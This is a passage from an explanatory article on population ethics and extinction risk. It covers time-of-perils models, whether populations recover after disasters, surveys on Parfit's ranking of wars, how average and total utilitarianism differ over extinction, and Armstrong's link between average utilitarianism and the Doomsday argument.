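The result changes if risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, a hypothesis known as the "time of perils". Let the danger last N centuries (N is now a length of time) and write V_safe for the expected value of the future once it is over. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

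fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term is less than fv. The second is the extra chance of getting through the dangerous period, multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. This table gives the value of a 10% cut, in centuries, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
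| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk has very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk only for a weekend and can expect a long, happy life afterwards, so spending heavily on survival makes sense. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

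One reason to think the danger might pass is that people may value safety more as they grow richer. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so society does best to move workers into safety work until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from new technology. Aschenbrenner's result also describes what society as a whole should do, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

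Some also suggest that settling other planets would protect humanity. Thorstad replies that this helps mainly against natural disasters such as asteroids. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad sets aside whether advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because he considers the question too large for the paper.

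His critics think this possibility matters a great deal. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources), argues that we should not treat the risk as a known constant. A danger such as nuclear war may recur for as long as the weapons exist, but a new technology may be dangerous mainly when it first arrives, or not at all. The reply puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5–10%, which it calls a subjective judgement.

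Even a probability that low can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall permanently to one in a million per century. In that case, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries, so the 5% chance adds 800 centuries to the expected value of the cut. The other 95%, in which the risk stays at 20% per century, adds less than a tenth of a century. Averaging the risks first would hide this, because the value of the future rises steeply as the risk approaches zero.

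*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* extends this reasoning by giving Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives only a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves an expected 10^48 lives. Dividing this by a hundred to allow for other dangers hardly affects the comparison with a charity that saves thousands of lives.

Thorstad responds that doubts about a safe future might still reduce the value of mitigation by a factor of a thousand to ten billion. Other objections could require further reductions, which might eventually eliminate the advantage. He adds that it matters exactly which hypothesis gets the small probability. If the risk in the example above fell only to 0.1% per century, the 5% chance would contribute 0.8 centuries instead of 800.

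A total utilitarian who maximises expected value can therefore give extinction overwhelming weight without believing that lasting safety is likely. But almost the whole case for doing so depends on the scenario in which safety lasts, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that scenario.

### Do populations recover from lesser disasters?

Thorstad's model treats every catastrophe as the end of humanity. Alexandrie and Eden examine the other half of Parfit's comparison, which is what happens after a disaster that leaves survivors. They accept that more good lives make the world better and that most lives will probably be in the far future. (An average utilitarian would agree with their rankings given a large enough background population, as Tarsney and Thomas show.)

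Let U be the number of people alive now after a disaster, as a share of the number without it, and let W be the corresponding share of all present and future lives. Without a disaster, both are 1. After near-term extinction, both are 0. Alexandrie and Eden define the long-term value ratio of preventing a disaster as

(W − 1)/(U − 1)

Dividing the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost immediately gives a ratio of 1 for extinction, because both losses are 100%.

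The ratio measures cost-effectiveness if governments care only about present lives and divide their safety budget as well as possible by that standard. Their last dollar then protects the same number of present lives whichever risk they spend it on. A donor who cares about all generations and has a small amount to add should therefore choose the risk where each present life saved brings the most lives in the long run.

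Take a disaster that kills 10% of the population, so that U is 0.9. Its ratio depends on what happens to the population afterwards:

| Long-run outcome | W | Long-term value ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population soon recovers fully | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| 5% of all lives lost | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Loss of 10% is permanent | 0.9 | 1 |
| Loss grows to 15% | 0.85 | 1.5 |

Preventing extinction is a better investment than preventing a smaller disaster if the population would recover from the smaller one. If the loss from the smaller disaster would be permanent, the two investments are equally good. If that loss would grow over time, which Alexandrie and Eden call amplification, preventing the smaller disaster is better.

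Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on how many children the survivors have, and standard population models make different predictions about this. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land and wealth for each survivor, so they have more children until the population is back at its limit. If social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster, and the loss is permanent.

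In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, survivors of a disaster are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they give up more income when they spend time raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people, including the 10% disaster. Population losses from larger disasters grow over time, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn that this calibration is uncertain and shows only that a ratio above 1 is possible.

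If the losses were permanent, Parfit's ranking would reverse. The 99% war would prevent 99% of all future lives, and going from that war to extinction would prevent only the remaining 1%. A total utilitarian would therefore consider the step from peace to the 99% war far worse, however large the future might be.

The result is more robust when a disaster also destroys capital. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories and buildings, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages don't change, and parents have no economic reason to change how many children they have. In economic models without a fixed limit on resources, the population stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1. A pandemic that kills as many people but leaves buildings standing could have a very different long-run effect.

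Alexandrie and Eden also apply this reasoning to saving lives today. A bed net programme can save a life from malaria for about $5,000. Giving the people it saves an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000 each. For $100, the combined programme saves about 0.0022 of a life and permanently enlarges the population in the same proportion. If there will be 10^24 future lives, that comes to

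0.0022 × 10^24 / (8 × 10^9) = 2.75 × 10^11 lives

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who made the estimate of 10^24, calculated that $100 spent on preventing biological catastrophes would save 2 × 10^8 lives, about a thousandth as many as the bed net plan. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the bed net plan on this basis. The bed net calculation assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, and they mention that technologies such as cloning could change how people reproduce.

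A Malthusian world might also return if families that have more children come to make up more of the population, or if machine labour grows until it runs out of land or energy. Populations would then recover from smaller disasters, and preventing extinction would regain its advantage over preventing those disasters. Even then, protecting farmland or other natural resources from permanent destruction could have a ratio of 1. A return to Malthusian conditions seems distant because birth rates in many countries are currently too low to keep the population stable.

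The assumption about governments is also questionable. The asteroid figures in the previous section suggest that governments leave very cheap ways of saving lives unused. If so, a donor should also consider how neglected each risk is. A donor also usually can't choose how severe a disaster to prevent. Better pandemic surveillance makes both mild and extreme pandemics less likely, so its real ratio is an average over disasters of many sizes. This averaging brings the ratios of different programmes closer together, which makes it harder to show either that preventing extinction is uniquely valuable or that something else is better.

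### Do people share Parfit's ranking?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction but replaced his 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants in the basic version agreed with him that the last step was worse.

The researchers suspected that sympathy for the victims was drawing attention away from the future, so they asked another group the same question about zebras. This time 44% of the British participants and 35% of the Americans considered the last step worse. The prompt about long-term consequences had less effect on the Americans than on the British, with 39% of Americans considering the last step worse. When the future was described as far better, a majority of the Americans (67%) did too, as the British had.

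They repeated the basic and better-future versions with University of Oxford students, of whom 37% agreed with Parfit in the basic version and 77% in the better-future version. Among 71 people they recruited whose main cause was reducing existential risk, the figures were 86% and 95%, although the 86% comes from only 28 people.

These answers do not show that most people reject the total rule. The basic version did not specify whether the population would recover, and a total utilitarian who expected the losses to be permanent would also choose the first step. In the better-future version, humanity would return to its original size but would also live without war or sadness, so we cannot tell how much of the change was due to recovery. In a separate survey, 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether an additional happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to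 7.

In more recent surveys, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. In one of the American samples, the median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk. Jones's selfish people would pay a similar share, so this figure is not evidence of concern for future generations.

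When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. The medians among Chinese respondents were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people, to make the scale of extinction more obvious. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction to become the highest priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they didn't prioritize it over other issues any more than the control group did. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities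 by consequences. Their priorities didn't differ from those of the untrained group, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. The researchers suggest that people may hold fairly fixed views about priorities, or may not have known how to apply the training to extinction.

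## When does an average utilitarian want to prevent extinction?

A total utilitarian counts extinction as the loss of every good life that would have followed, while an average utilitarian cares only about how those lives would change the average. Broome (1992), in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, remarks that the two theories differ most over extinction. For a total utilitarian, even a slight chance that global warming will wipe out humanity may be the dominant consideration in climate policy. On at least some versions of the average rule, the same chance may be negligible, because extinction might hardly change the average welfare of the people who do live.

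### When future people raise the average

Let C be the current generation and F the future people who will exist only if humanity survives. Write |C| and |F| for how many people there are in each group, and c and f for their average welfare. Without F, the average is c. With F, it is (|C|c + |F|f)/(|C| + |F|), so adding F changes the average by

|F|(f − c)/(|C| + |F|)

This is positive only if f is greater than c, so future people have to be better off than the people already counted, not just have lives worth living. If they would be as well off as we are, an average utilitarian has no reason to want them to exist, however happy everyone is.

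The formula also limits how much survival can be worth. The fraction |F|/(|C| + |F|) is always below 1, so the gain in the average can never reach f − c. The total has no such limit. Suppose that 10 billion people live at welfare 100 and that future people would live at 120:

| Future people | Gain in the average | Gain in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1.2 trillion |
| 90 billion | 18 | 10.8 trillion |
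| 990 billion | 19.8 | 119 trillion |
| 10^17 | almost 20 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

The first 90 billion future people bring nine tenths of the largest possible gain in the average. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the consequence with a choice between two ways to improve a world of 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. However many new people we create, the average stays below 1.5, so an average utilitarian helps the existing people. A total utilitarian creates the new people if there would be more than about 6.7 billion of them.

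So far we have assumed that C is equally well off with or without F, but a real catastrophe also harms the people alive when it happens. That is why, in the last case of the ten-state example, the average was slightly higher without the disaster (101) than with it (100), even though the 90 future populations would have lived at only 90. If there were 200 future populations instead of 90, all still living good lives at 90, the average without the disaster would be (10 × 200 + 200 × 90)/210, or about 95. An average utilitarian state would then prefer the disaster, because 95 is below 100.

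### Averaged over whom?

These calculations leave out everyone who has already died. In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) complains that philosophers discuss average utilitarianism as if it were one theory. He distinguishes six versions that cover all of human history but differ in where they average and where they add. Tarsney and Thomas count at least twelve across this paper and another Hurka published that year. The versions can disagree completely about extinction.

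The most familiar version of average utilitarianism averages lifetime happiness over all the lives ever lived. Hurka imagines a history in which lives have so far contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, on a scale where the best lives today contain 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and future lives will contain only 90,000. Under this rule, people should stop having children and let humanity die out, even though their children would have been extraordinarily happy.

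Another version averages the happiness of the people alive at each moment and adds up these averages over time. In Hurka's example, each further year of human existence then adds a large positive number, while a year without people adds nothing, so humanity should continue. But this version also has the unpleasant implication that, in a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year, we should kill a person who enjoys 900, because that person lowers the average at every moment they are alive.

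Hurka also mentions theories that ignore the past, and leaving out the past can reverse the verdict, as it did in the ten-state example. To compare all three versions, suppose that the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far had an average welfare of 50, that 10 billion people now live at 100, and that 100 billion future people would live at 90. Survival would raise the average for everyone who ever lives from about 55 to 71, but lower the average for present and future people from 100 to 91. The third version adds up the averages at each time, so every further period would add 90 to the total. An average utilitarian who counts only present and future people would therefore let humanity end, while followers of the other two versions would try to save it.

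Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, defends a version of average utilitarianism that averages the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year, then adds up the averages for all years. Because each life counts only in its year of birth, dying early can only make that life go worse, not remove it from a later average. The rule therefore no longer favours killing people who are less happy than average. It also avoids an objection that goes back to Parfit. If we average over everyone who ever lives, new discoveries about how well the ancient Egyptians lived could change whether it is good to have a child today, which seems absurd.

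On Grill's rule, the value of the future depends on how long humanity lasts and how well people live, but not on how many of them there are. This gives a new argument for Parfit's ranking of the two wars. If a war kills 99% of humanity and the population never recovers, but the survivors' descendants live as well as people would have without the war, it does not lower the average in any future year, whereas extinction removes all of those averages. A total utilitarian who expected the population loss to be permanent would rank the wars the other way, as the previous section explained.

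Under this rule, five million years in which everyone has a welfare of 1,000 are worth no more than five billion years at a welfare of 1. Grill is willing to accept this, but suggests giving high averages extra weight for readers who aren't. Hurka asks why we should average across people but add across times when the two problems have the same form. Averaging across times as well would remove the inconsistency, but it would again permit extinction whenever future years would be slightly less happy than past ones. Grill concludes that averaging suits only future lives that are worth living, and that existing people and miserable lives need a different rule.

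### How a large background population changes the rule

Tarsney and Thomas think the most plausible version of average utilitarianism takes the average over everyone who ever lives. On that version, the background population Z, with size |Z| and average welfare z, can matter more than the current generation.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that as Z grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank outcomes as critical-level utilitarianism does with a critical level of z. Under critical-level utilitarianism, each person adds w − k to the value of the world, where w is the person's welfare and k is the critical level, so adding someone whose welfare is below k makes the world worse. Total utilitarianism is the case in which k is zero.

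The reason takes only a few steps. Suppose that we can add a population X to Z. Measure everyone's welfare by how far it lies above or below z, and write V(X) for the sum of these differences over the people in X. The differences in Z cancel out, so the average of the combined population is

z + V(X)/(|X| + |Z|)

If Z is much larger than any population we could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the highest V(X) has the highest average. The critical-level rule also maximises V(X).

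How large Z has to be depends on the choice. In the earlier example, the choice is between raising 10 billion existing people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating new people at 1.5. If there would be 100 billion new people and there is no background population, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so the average utilitarian helps the existing people. With 10 billion background people at welfare 0, the averages become 1 and 1.33, and the average utilitarian creates the new people, as a total utilitarian would. The average utilitarian switches when Z reaches about 4.3 billion, less than half the size of the current generation.

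Real background populations are far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs went extinct 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for as long as the Earth stays habitable, and each lived for a century, there would be about 10^17 future people. Life on other planets could make Z larger still. The universe is at least 154 times the size of the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, more than 99% of all life is beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about life on other planets than about the animals.

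### What survival is worth with and without Z

Suppose that extinction is certain unless the current generation makes a sacrifice. If it makes none, its average welfare is c. Tarsney and Thomas calculate the largest total sacrifice that an average utilitarian would accept as

[|Z||F|(f − z) + |C||F|(f − c)]/(|Z| + |C|)

This equals |F|(f − A), where A is the average welfare of Z and C together. If humanity dies out, the average over everyone is A. If it survives, each future person adds a surplus of f − A, and the current generation can give up welfare equal to the total surplus before the average falls back to A. So A acts as a critical level, close to c when Z is small and close to z when Z is large.

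Adding Z can therefore change whether an average utilitarian prefers extinction. Suppose the current generation is 10 billion people at welfare 1.5, and 10^17 future people would live at welfare 1. With no background population, A is 1.5 and the formula gives −5 × 10^16. The future people would lower the average, so an average utilitarian prefers extinction. Adding 10^13 background individuals at welfare 0 lowers A to about 0.0015, and the formula gives almost 10^17, so survival justifies an enormous sacrifice. Any background population above 5 billion at welfare 0 would also make an average utilitarian prefer survival. If the 10^13 individuals had a welfare of 3 instead, A would be about 3, and an average utilitarian would prefer extinction even if future people were better off than we are.

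A sacrifice is one way to pay for survival. Another is to forgo a benefit that the current generation could have enjoyed by letting the catastrophe happen. If its average welfare is c when humanity survives, the largest total benefit worth forgoing is

[|Z||F|(f − z) + |C||F|(f − c)]/(|Z| + |C| + |F|)

The additional |F| in the denominator makes a large difference. Tarsney and Thomas describe what happens as Z grows:

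- If F is much larger than C, and C much larger than Z, the benefit is about |C|(f − c). It hardly depends on how many future people there would be.
- If F is much larger than Z, and Z much larger than C, the benefit is about |Z|(f − z). It grows with the background population.
- If Z is much larger than F, and F much larger than C, the benefit is about |F|(f − z). It grows with the future population, just as it does on the critical-level rule.

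They then assume 10 billion people in the current generation, 10^17 future people at welfare 2 and a background population at welfare 0. The current generation has a welfare of 1.5 if the catastrophe happens and 1 if humanity survives, except where they solve for its welfare. The last column compares the value of saving humanity with the value of raising the current generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5.

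| Rule and size of Z | Largest sacrifice | Largest benefit forgone | Value of survival relative to raising C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, no Z | 5 × 10^16 | about 10^10 | about 2 |
| Average, 10^13 | 1.9985 × 10^17 | 2.0008 × 10^13 | about 4,000 |
| Average, 10^20 | 2 × 10^17 | 1.998 × 10^17 | about 40 million |
| Critical level 0 | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^17 | 40 million |

The acceptable sacrifice is huge in every row. Even with no background population, the average utilitarian would accept a loss of 5 million units per living person, on a scale where a very good life scores 2. Nobody could lose that much, so in practice the average utilitarian would accept any sacrifice that people could make, because almost any amount of present misery becomes small when averaged over 10^17 happy descendants.

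The benefits an average utilitarian would forgo to prevent extinction depend much more on the background population, Z. With no background population, the agent would forgo up to 1 unit per living person, so it would choose extinction if letting humanity die out raised everyone now alive from 1 to 2.1. With 10^13 background individuals, the benefit would have to exceed 2,000 units per person, and with 10^20, about 20 million. Broome's remark that extinction might not matter much therefore fits an average utilitarian who ignores the background population and compares survival with benefits to people now alive.

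In practice, people can only change the probability of extinction, so Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how much welfare each living person should give up for a small cut in the risk. They start from a 50% risk of catastrophe and assume that agents maximise the expected average. With no background population, lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth two billionths of a unit of welfare per person. The same reduction is worth four millionths of a unit with a background population of 10^13, and 0.02 units with one of 10^20, which is 2% of the welfare of someone at welfare level 1.

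Unless Z is much larger than F, the sacrifice an average utilitarian would make to reduce the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe already is. If humanity survives, its descendants dilute a present sacrifice until it barely affects the average (as they would dilute a reward that depends on survival). The sacrifice therefore matters mainly if the catastrophe happens anyway. An average utilitarian would sacrifice about twice as much for the same small cut in risk if the starting risk were 25% instead of 50%. The starting risk doesn't affect how much a critical-level utilitarian would sacrifice.

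### How good are the lives in the background?

Whether survival is good or bad for an average utilitarian depends on z, while the size of Z affects how strongly they care about extinction. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if Z consists mostly of small animals, z is probably close to zero, because most of these animals have short lives and many die very young. An average utilitarian would then behave much like a total utilitarian.

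People often adopt averaging to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one made up of far more lives that are barely worth living. The total rule implies this conclusion and the average rule does not. But if z is zero and Z is large enough, the average rule does imply that adding the larger population of barely good lives to the world would be better than adding the excellent ones.

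If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, z is negative. Mogensen points out that an average utilitarian might then value human survival even if future lives were not worth living, provided they were less bad than the average animal's. Parfit considered such implications a serious objection. In his example, tyrants torment most of humanity but promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. Under the average rule, people should have the children. Ordinary people seem less sure that this is wrong. Mogensen and his colleagues found that people comparing concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average, while people asked in the abstract leaned slightly against it, with a mean of 3.31 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

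If Z consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, z could have any value. If z is high, the average rule would act like a critical-level rule with a high critical level. Mogensen notes that on such a rule most animal lives make the world worse even if they are pleasant, so the harm that humans do to wildlife would no longer be a strong reason against human survival. Many human lives could also fall below that level.

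Tarsney and Thomas add that this dependence on distant lives would let others manipulate average utilitarians. They imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda Galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with short, bland lives and send us proof. This would push z towards zero, and we would start to act like total utilitarians. We could not do the same to them, because a total utilitarian's choices don't depend on the background population.

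### Should animals and the past count?

Z consists mostly of small animals, so one might object that a mouse should count for less than a person in the size of a population. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth for a mouse. Tarsney and Thomas reply that any such weights conflict with the idea that equal interests deserve equal consideration, and that plausible weights would still leave a very large background population. With Kagan's figure, the past mammals count as roughly 10^16 people. Weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, of which humans have about 2,875 times as many as mice, they still count as more than 10^13. The calculations use this figure of 10^13, so their results already allow for the objection.

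The effect is weaker but still present if the background population excludes animals and includes only the 100 billion or so humans of the past. If their average welfare was 0.5 on the scale used above, an average utilitarian would give up 16 units per living person to save humanity. That is far less than the 2,000 units with weighted mammals, but well above the 1 unit with no background population.

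Another objection is that we should ignore everyone our choices cannot affect. An agent who did this would average only over its causal future. This again gives the average over present and future people, so the agent would want to prevent extinction only if future people would be better off than we are. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the restriction gives up one of consequentialism's main attractions, the idea that we should make the world as a whole better. They also show that it can put agents at different times in conflict even when they share the same theory and information. Neither reply is likely to persuade someone who finds it absurd that the welfare of ancient Egyptians should matter to our choices, since the restriction removes that problem.

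Their remaining reply is that the future also contains a large background population. Most of our choices will hardly change how many wild animals, including at least 10^12 mammals, live at each level of welfare over the next century. Even human extinction might leave many of them unaffected if the cause were an engineered pandemic, which Mogensen considers unlikely to threaten distantly related species. This is harder to say of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

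This reply also depends on how much animals count. With Kagan's weight for a mouse, the mammals of the next century count as 20 billion people, twice the current generation. Weighted by lifespan and cortical neurons, they count as only about 35 million. Tarsney and Thomas point out that for most choices, nearly all present and near-future humans are part of the background too. But a catastrophe that kills everyone alive would change most of those lives, so they are not part of the background when we compare extinction with survival. An average utilitarian who ignores the past and gives animals the smaller weights therefore has almost no background population, and would give up only about 1 unit per living person to save humanity.

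## Why can an average utilitarian act as if doom were likelier than it believes?

Whether an average utilitarian wants humanity to survive depends on how well off future people would be. But even if it wants humanity to survive and thinks this likely, it puts less than a total utilitarian would into anything that is useful only if humanity survives. An observer who mistook it for a total utilitarian would conclude that it expected humanity to end soon. It makes the same bets as someone who accepts the Doomsday argument, a disputed argument that humanity is likely to end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests.

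### The Doomsday argument

The doomsday argument goes back to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Bostrom introduces it with two urns in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, but you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from one of them. Drawing a 7 is 100,000 times likelier from the urn with ten balls, so if the odds were even before the draw, you can be 99.999% sure that you picked that urn.

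The Doomsday argument treats people like the balls. About 60 billion people were born before you, according to Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, so your birth rank is about 60 billion. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. After thinking about asteroids, nuclear war and other dangers, you give the smaller number a probability of 5%. If you could equally well have had any birth rank, your actual rank had a chance of 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller number is now

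(0.05/200 billion) / (0.05/200 billion + 0.95/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The controversial step is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in your reference class (the group you count yourself among, such as all humans). SSA doesn't require that any random selection took place. Bostrom supports it with the case of a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, 90 of them painted blue on the outside and ten red. However the prisoners got there, each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet on blue, 90 of them will win.

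Another of his cases is closer to the Doomsday argument. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people in cells 2 to 100. If you are one of these people and learn that you are in cell 1, under SSA you should be 99% confident that the coin landed tails.

The same reasoning gives strange results in other cases. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve, who know that a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants. Under SSA, being among the first two of billions of people would be so unlikely that they can be almost certain Eve will not become pregnant, even if the ordinary chance is one half. Bostrom argues that the worst apparent consequences of such cases disappear on closer analysis, but suggests that SSA may be defensible only with a narrower reference class than all observers.

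### Bets that pay only if humanity survives

Armstrong gets the same pattern from an agent's values, without using birth ranks. Suppose that ω people will ever live if humanity ends soon and Ω if it survives, and that survival has probability p. An average utilitarian can choose one of two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event with probability p occurs.

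If we treat £1 as one unit of welfare, a total utilitarian is indifferent between the two coupons. For an average utilitarian, one unit adds 1/ω to the average in the smaller population but only 1/Ω in the larger one. The survival coupon pays only in the larger population, so it is worth p/Ω. The unrelated coupon can pay in either, so it is worth p[(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]. Although both coupons are equally likely to pay, the unrelated one is worth 1.9 times as much if p is 0.9 and Ω is ten times ω.

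In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), Armstrong expresses this as a revealed probability, which is the probability an observer would infer from an agent's bets, given an assumption about what the agent values. To find it, we compare a survival bet with one unit of welfare for certain. For the average utilitarian, the certain unit is worth (1 − p)/ω + p/Ω, and a bet that pays r units if humanity survives is worth rp/Ω. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between them if r times the probability of survival equalled 1. An observer who takes the agent for a total utilitarian therefore finds the r at which it is indifferent and infers that it puts survival at 1/r. This is

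p′ = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]

With p = 0.9 and Ω = 10ω, p′ is 0.09/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.47. The average utilitarian therefore wants the survival bet to pay at least 2.1 units. A total utilitarian with the same beliefs would accept 1.1, and so would a selfish agent who expected to be alive to collect. The observer infers that the average utilitarian believes the chance of doom is 53%, when it actually believes the chance is 10%.

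The gap between p and p′ depends on how much larger the population would be if humanity survived. If Ω equals ω, p′ equals p. If Ω is twice ω, p′ is 82%, and if it is a hundred times ω, p′ is 8%. With Bostrom's numbers (p = 0.95 and Ω = 1,000ω), p′ is 1.9%, the same probability that the Doomsday argument gives the larger population. The results match because both calculations multiply p by 1/Ω and 1 − p by 1/ω. In the Doomsday argument, these fractions are the chances of having your birth rank. In the average utilitarian's calculation, they are the amounts that one unit of welfare adds to the average. Neither calculation changes the probabilities of events unrelated to survival.

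In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* (2018), Armstrong imagines a 50% chance that a disaster will end humanity in ten years, and an agent who can use some resources now or in 20 years. A selfish agent waits if the resources would be worth more than twice as much later. If Ω, the total population if humanity survives, is ten times ω, the total if it doesn't, an average utilitarian waits only if they would be worth more than 11 times as much.

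The size of the effect also depends on who counts in the average. Suppose there are 10 billion people now, there will be 10^17 more if humanity survives, and the agent believes survival is 90% likely. If nobody else counts, the revealed probability of survival is about one in a million. If the average also includes 10^20 past animals, the revealed probability is 89.99%, because 10^17 more individuals hardly change the size of the population. So when the background population is large enough that an average utilitarian makes the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian, the agent also stops acting as if doom were likelier than it believes.

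A large population dilutes harms in the same way as benefits. If Armstrong's Adam and Eve are average utilitarians, they can believe that the chance of pregnancy is one half and still ignore it, because the pain of a pregnancy would hardly lower an average over billions of descendants. Armstrong also considers a world government that promises to create huge numbers of people if gamma-ray bursts from space injure the existing population. If the new people are as happy as everyone else was before the bursts, the injuries lower the average by less. An average utilitarian would see this as a remedy. A total utilitarian might welcome the extra lives, but would consider the injuries just as bad as before.

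### Preparing for survival is different from making it likelier

The revealed probability describes how an average utilitarian values preparation that is useful only if humanity survives. It doesn't measure the value of lowering the risk, because that depends on whether survival would raise average welfare, and the formula for p′ contains no welfare levels. Two average utilitarians could both bet as if survival had a probability of 47%, while one would pay a great deal to prevent extinction and the other, who expects future people to be worse off, would pay nothing.

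An archive of knowledge that helps only later generations is a survival bet, so an average utilitarian values it less than a total utilitarian with the same beliefs would. Medicine to comfort the last people alive would help only if humanity were dying out, which is the outcome with the smaller population. An average utilitarian values that medicine as much as a total utilitarian who thinks the chance of doom is 53%. A mission to deflect an asteroid changes the probability of survival, so p′ can't be used to value it.

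An observer could use this difference to tell whether an agent really expects doom. Suppose a programme would halve the chance of doom. Someone who believes the chance is 53% expects the programme to lower it by more than 26 percentage points. The average utilitarian, who believes it is 10%, expects a reduction of 5 points, even though the two agents would make the same bets on survival.

Some preparation for survival can still be worthwhile when the revealed probability is low. If Ω is ten times ω, nine tenths of all people will live later. An archive that gave each of those later people one unit would raise the expected average by 0.81, while giving one unit for certain to each of the first ω people would raise it by only 0.19. The average utilitarian therefore prefers the archive by about four to one, and a total utilitarian by about eight to one.

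### Investing for later generations

Armstrong also extended the idea to a series of generations. Humanity survives from each generation to the next with probability p. (Armstrong's post introduces p as the probability of extinction, but in his formulas it is the probability of survival.) If humanity survives, the number of people who have ever lived is multiplied by q. Each generation can consume a resource now, for a benefit of X, or invest it so that the next generation receives rX.

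A total utilitarian compares X with prX, and so invests if pr > 1.

An average utilitarian divides each benefit by the number of people who will ever live, which is still unknown. Let C be the expected value of 1 divided by that number. Consuming now is worth XC. If humanity reaches the next generation, it faces the same prospects but with every population figure q times as large, so this expected value becomes C/q. Investing is therefore worth prXC/q, and an average utilitarian invests only if pr/q > 1.

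With p = 0.9 and q = 1.1, the total utilitarian requires a return of about 11% per generation and the average utilitarian about 22%. At a return of 15%, the total utilitarian invests and the average utilitarian consumes. The average utilitarian acts like a total utilitarian who believes the probability of surviving each generation is p/q, or 82%. The difference compounds, so a unit of welfare ten generations from now has a weight of 0.35 for the total utilitarian and 0.13 for the average utilitarian.

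Extinction risk makes the total utilitarian impatient too. In every scenario that *The Paradox of Doom* considers, this risk makes people less willing to wait, whereas having children can offset at least part of the impatience that comes from individual mortality. The average utilitarian applies a further discount for growth in the number of people. This extra discount would shrink if births per generation levelled off, because each generation would then add a smaller proportion to the number who have ever lived. q would fall towards 1, and the two utilitarians would come to require almost the same return.

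### When a small chance of a small population dominates

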